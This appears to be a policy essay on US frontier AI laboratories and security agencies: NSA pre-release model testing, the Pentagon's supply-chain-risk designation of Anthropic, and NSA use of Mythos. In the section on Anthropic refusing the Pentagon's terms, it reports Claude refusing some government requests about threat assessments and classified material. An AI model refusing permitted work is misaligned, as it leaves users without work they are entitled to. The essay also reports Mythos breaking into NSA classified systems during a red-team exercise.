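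Chinese laboratories would also find it hard to leave. On 16 October 2026 China proposed adding 40 technologies, including some AI models, to its list of export controls. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that a company must already register before transferring ownership or control of any of these technologies to a foreign entity. A laboratory that wanted to become Singaporean, for example, would have to tell the Chinese government first.

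A new laboratory has more freedom to choose its home country, and France's Mistral shows that one can start outside the United States and China. An established laboratory can mainly choose which additional governments to answer to. It can keep its own staff outside the two-day rule by not opening an office in China. It can also run only older or smaller models in the Gulf and keep its newest weights at home, so that the host state cannot seize them. The laboratory then has somewhat less computing power for its best models, and every copy of the newest weights remains within reach of its own government.

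## Whether a laboratory can take an agency's help and still refuse its demands

An American laboratory that wants the NSA's help is asking a government that also tests its models, buys them and can punish it.

| Role | Who has it | Example from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser | The NSA, the intelligence director, and the Defense and Energy Departments | The president told them to form security partnerships with willing companies |
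| Tester | The NSA, and the Commerce Department's testing centre | The NSA's director took charge of deciding which models are dangerous hackers |
| Customer | The Defense Department, including the NSA | The Pentagon wanted Anthropic's Claude for "all lawful uses" |
| Punisher | The Defense and Commerce Departments | The Pentagon banned Claude from its supply chain, and Commerce restricted exports of two Anthropic models |

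The Defense Department has all four roles. A laboratory can legally decline most of the help, but it needs to know whether it could lose the government's help as an adviser by refusing it as a customer.

### A hacking test with a secret pass mark

In section 3 of Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June 2026, the White House gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to design a way of testing advanced models. It was to work as follows:

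1. The agencies maintain a classified benchmark, a set of tests that measure how well a model can hack. They share the results with developers "as appropriate".
2. The NSA's director determines what counts as a covered frontier model, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others.
3. A developer can ask whether a model it is still building would qualify.
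4. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
5. The developer and the government choose together which partners get the model early.

The developer's part in this is voluntary. Under section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises a compulsory licence or permit for releasing a model.

The order also provides for "appropriate" protection of confidentiality, cybersecurity and intellectual property, and against insider risk, the danger that somebody with permission to use the model copies or leaks it. But it does not define "appropriate", and it gives companies no rights they can enforce in court, so a laboratory would need to put the protections in a contract before handing anything over.

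Officials met OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and other companies at the White House on 4 August to go through a draft of the arrangement. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the administration does not plan to publish it. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the draft covers closed models that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. It leaves out models whose weights anyone can download.

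During the 30 days, the models would be kept in high-security environments with detailed logs, and "employees would be limited from accessing models". Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, takes "employees" to mean the laboratory's own staff, in which case the review could interrupt the laboratory's safety work on the model. But the term may refer to government employees, which would make the rule just the promised protection against insiders. Outsiders cannot tell which reading is right because the text is secret.

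Nolan also reports that officials asked for models as close to launch as possible. This makes the test more realistic but also gives officials more influence, because a laboratory about to launch has more to lose from a delay.

### Which laboratories take part?

Laboratories can also have their models tested by CAISI, a centre within the Commerce Department. It made agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024, and with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. The centre renegotiated the 2024 agreements to reflect instructions from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, according to AI Law Wiki's *News CAISI Google Microsoft xAI May 2026* (2026). Lutnick's department also controls exports, so a laboratory that prefers a civilian tester still deals with a department that can block its sales abroad.

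The NSA wants much broader access. Its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said on 27 August that the agency wanted "access to all the models" and planned to use it. Defense One pointed out that "access" could mean using a model through the company's own service, running a copy on government computers, or receiving a model to test the security of classified networks. The risks differ greatly, since the weights can stay with the laboratory in the first case, while the government also has them in the second.

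Kosiba did not show that the voluntary programme was running, but OpenAI used it soon afterwards. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, confirmed that the administration had reviewed its Astra model before release. He said the review was not mandatory, "but we of course did it" (NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Astra*). Google was also arranging government access to Gemini 4 Argon before its wide release, according to Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is Google’s most ambitious AI model yet*. No public record shows what the reviewers found or whether the NSA's director formally designated either model.

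Altman's "of course" suggests that a large laboratory would find it hard to refuse. A source told Axios that Trump's AI framework relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces" (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026).

### Anthropic refuses the Pentagon's terms

Anthropic provides the best evidence of what happens when a laboratory refuses. It would not let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without human involvement. Anthropic argued that current models were too unreliable for such weapons and that mass surveillance threatened Americans' privacy. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted AI contractors to allow all lawful uses of their models.

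The Pentagon also had practical complaints. According to PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), the court record describes Claude refusing some government requests about threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted messages that described violence. Anthropic had built a version called Claude Gov to handle more of this work, but kept its two restrictions. A disagreement over a sensitive military operation abroad then made officials more worried that Claude might fail when they needed it.

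In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic. That month President Trump and Hegseth also accused the company of endangering national security and called it a supply chain risk. These positions are hard to reconcile, since together they imply that the military must both have Claude and get rid of it.

In March the government formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two different laws, and Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court.

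| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can be a risk | An adversary that may sabotage or subvert government systems | Any person able to deny, disrupt or manipulate how the technology works |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
| Ruling | August: unlawful, and retaliation for Anthropic's public statements | 25 September: lawful, by two votes to one |
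| Position in early December | Ruling still appears to be in effect | Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case |

The San Francisco judge, Rita Lin, had temporarily blocked parts of the government's action in the spring, before her final ruling. The judges in Washington said they had "no quarrel" with her conclusions but were applying a broader law. They said they had no reason to doubt Anthropic's noble intentions, but the question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

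The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after delivering it. The majority still found enough risk because Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains. The majority also relied on Claude's past refusals, although Anthropic had since resolved them. Every laboratory trains its own models and most can update them, so Anthropic differed mainly in having openly restricted some uses. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, thought the majority had read the word "manipulate" too broadly.

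In its petition of 13 October, Anthropic argued that the ruling gives Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, and that he had skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). Leon Panetta, a former CIA director, supported a rehearing (Foretek's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* (2026)). The government opposed it on 18 November, saying the case raised no broad legal question (Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026)). Two days later, Morse (2026) said in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had announced no decision by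 early December.

For now, the Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors from using it in their work for the department. The ruling does not ban Claude from the rest of the government.

### The NSA keeps using Mythos

The designation did not stop the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, from using Anthropic's models. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that in May the NSA was testing Mythos and the White House was preparing guidance to let agencies get around the designation. The New York Times reported in August that the NSA was using Mythos experimentally to test the defences of American military networks. The agency was also evaluating whether the model could find weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks.

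The NSA had good reason to want Mythos. Senator Mark Warner said General Rudd, the agency's director, had told him that the model broke into almost all of the NSA's classified systems within hours. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* reports that a US official later said Warner had misunderstood and that the work was a red-team exercise on internal networks. Even by the official's account, the NSA was using a blacklisted company's model to find weaknesses in its own defences.

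The Commerce Department then interrupted the work. On 12 June, Secretary Lutnick wrote to Anthropic requiring a licence before it exported or transferred its Mythos and Fable models, even to its own foreign employees (Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026)). Anthropic responded by disabling access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Later that month, some NSA analysts learned that they would lose access to Mythos 5, though others may have kept older versions under earlier arrangements.

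The analysts lost access because of the export controls, not the Pentagon's designation. The government withdrew the controls at the end of June, after working with Anthropic to strengthen the models' security. The NSA was later free to use the models again. There is no public evidence that Anthropic cut off the NSA to put pressure on the government.

### Who can switch off a model?

The president's national security memorandum of 5 June addressed the question behind the Pentagon's dispute. Section 2(c) directs agencies to ensure that no company can "prevent use of, disable or degrade, or materially modify" an AI system that the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. The wording is ambiguous, and the exception for approval might apply only to modifications, in which case a company could not even keep the ability to switch a system off. The White House's *Fact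 Sheet* (2026) describes a milder rule, under which a company could do any of these things with prior approval.

The government's reason is sensible. A commander needs to know that a supplier will not turn off a tool during an operation, and the fact sheet criticizes earlier policy for leaving the armed forces dependent on single suppliers. But a laboratory may need to be able to turn off a model for security. If an intruder has tampered with the model, or the model has started breaking into other computers, the laboratory would want to shut it down without waiting for approval.

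A laboratory could satisfy section 2(c) by giving the government a copy of the weights to run on an isolated network. The laboratory would then be unable to interfere, but it couldn't protect that copy either. A laboratory that had spent heavily to reach SL5 would rely on the government to secure the same weights.

Section 3(b) requires the officials responsible for national security systems to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with section 2. This includes work as a subcontractor. An agency head can grant an exception for up to a year and must report it to two senior White House advisers within 30 days. The law firm Crowell & Moring expects agencies to turn the principles in section 2 into contract terms (*National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*, 2026).

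The possible reasons for an exception include testing and "threat intelligence sharing". The White House evidently foresaw that a contract dispute could interrupt security cooperation and wanted a way to continue it. But a laboratory that received intelligence under such an exception would depend on an official's temporary permission. The voluntary partnerships described in section 4(c) might avoid this problem if they are not contracts. The memorandum does not require laboratories to accept section 2(c) in return for that help, but it does not rule out such a requirement.

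### Complaints about the secret rules

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations raised a common objection to the August framework in a post that Forlini quotes, writing that the country cannot regulate such an important technology with "secret, voluntary rules". Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that wants stronger AI regulation, objected that a rulebook does not work if only technology companies know what is in it. Representative Lori Trahan has co-sponsored a bill to have a civilian agency oversee frontier models in public.

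Smaller laboratories also complain of being left out. A person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that only a handful of companies attended. A company that wasn't there has to guess which models the rules cover, while its larger rivals help choose who gets early access.

CAISI has stopped publishing its findings, so outsiders cannot compare them with the NSA director's decisions either. In his *CAISI Letter* (2026), Senator Budd noted that reports of this change came soon after the president asked for a classified benchmark.

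The government has a good case for keeping the benchmark itself secret. Published hacking tests would help developers train their models to get a particular result, and might show foreign agencies what the NSA considers difficult. But these risks do not explain why the rules are secret too, and the White House has not clearly explained it either. The government could hide its test questions and still publish how long it keeps a model, who may use it and whether it deletes its copy.

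Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, criticized the arrangement as a "de facto licensing regime". The White House denies that it is overseeing models and has said that such overreach would have "chilling effects on free speech and innovation", according to the law firm King & Spalding (2026). Section 3(c) supports the denial, since the order does not require developers to get permission.

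But section 3(c) limits only what section 3 authorises, and the government can use other laws. It imposed the export controls on Anthropic ten days after the president signed the order. Later in June, White House officials asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 at first only to partners the government had approved, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI worked with officials before releasing the model more widely in July. These cases show that a laboratory that skips the voluntary review may still need the government's goodwill to launch a model. They do not show that the government punishes refusal, because neither company had publicly refused a test.

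Another problem is that the NSA, the main judge of a model's hacking ability, also wants to use that ability. In May, Representative Jim Himes told a security conference it would be "insane" not to give the NSA the most capable hacking tools, Defense One reported. That is a reasonable argument for giving the NSA such models, but a weak one for letting it decide in secret which models count as dangerous. The order allows restrictions on how the government uses a model during the 30 days, so a laboratory could insist that the agency only test the model and not use it against anyone's network until a separate contract allows it.

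### Is security help a form of leverage?

The Anthropic case worries people who want laboratories to keep their distance from agencies. After Anthropic refused to allow certain uses of its product, the government acted against it under laws meant to protect the government's supply chain. One judge found that the government was retaliating for the company's public statements. If officials will treat a refusal as a security threat, they might also threaten to withdraw warnings, vetting or testing from a laboratory that depends on that help.

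The dispute can also be read as a purchasing disagreement that became unusually bitter. The Pentagon wanted terms that Anthropic would not accept, so it stopped buying Claude and made its contractors stop too. The appeals court in Washington took roughly this view when it rejected the retaliation claim. Much of the cooperation between Anthropic and the government continued. The NSA kept using Mythos, and on 3 December officials met Anthropic and five other companies to discuss outside audits and internal controls under a voluntary AI safety accord (CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026)).

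Several kinds of evidence would help to decide between these readings:

| Evidence | If officials use security help as leverage | If it was only a purchasing dispute | What is public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat warnings sent to Anthropic | Fewer or later warnings after February | No change, compared with other laboratories | Nothing |
| Officials' messages during the contract talks | Threats to withdraw help or testing | Arguments about uses and reliability | No known threat of this kind |
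| Terms of the section 4(c) partnerships | Help only for companies that accept all lawful uses | No link to military sales | No terms published |
| The Pentagon's file on Anthropic | Findings from security tests | Experience as a customer | Mostly refusals during government use |

On present evidence, the purchasing dispute explains more. Nobody has shown that an agency withheld a warning from Anthropic or threatened to. But the government may have kept cooperating largely because it wanted Mythos, and a laboratory with a less useful model could not count on the same treatment. There is also no public sign that Anthropic depended on officials for its security, so the case doesn't show how they would treat a laboratory that did.

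An agency would have more leverage over a laboratory if its help were hard to replace. It cannot easily withdraw a published advisory from one company, and a laboratory that loses a government red team can hire a commercial one. Relying on the government for personnel vetting is riskier. A laboratory might allow only people with government clearances to work with its best weights. If the president then suspended those clearances, as he did at the security firm SentinelOne in 2025, the laboratory could lose the ability to run its own model safely. Classified hardware creates a similar dependence if only the agency can repair it or supply new keys.

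A laboratory could accept government vetting and classified devices and still be able to refuse the government's demands, but it would have to prepare before any dispute began. It could use the vetting as an extra check while keeping its own rules about who may reach the weights, so that losing a clearance did not automatically lock anyone out. It could also keep a tested replacement for any classified device. Running two systems would cost more, and at SL5 the replacement might be less secure than the agency's equipment. The laboratory would have to decide how much protection it was willing to lose before giving in to a demand it thought was wrong.
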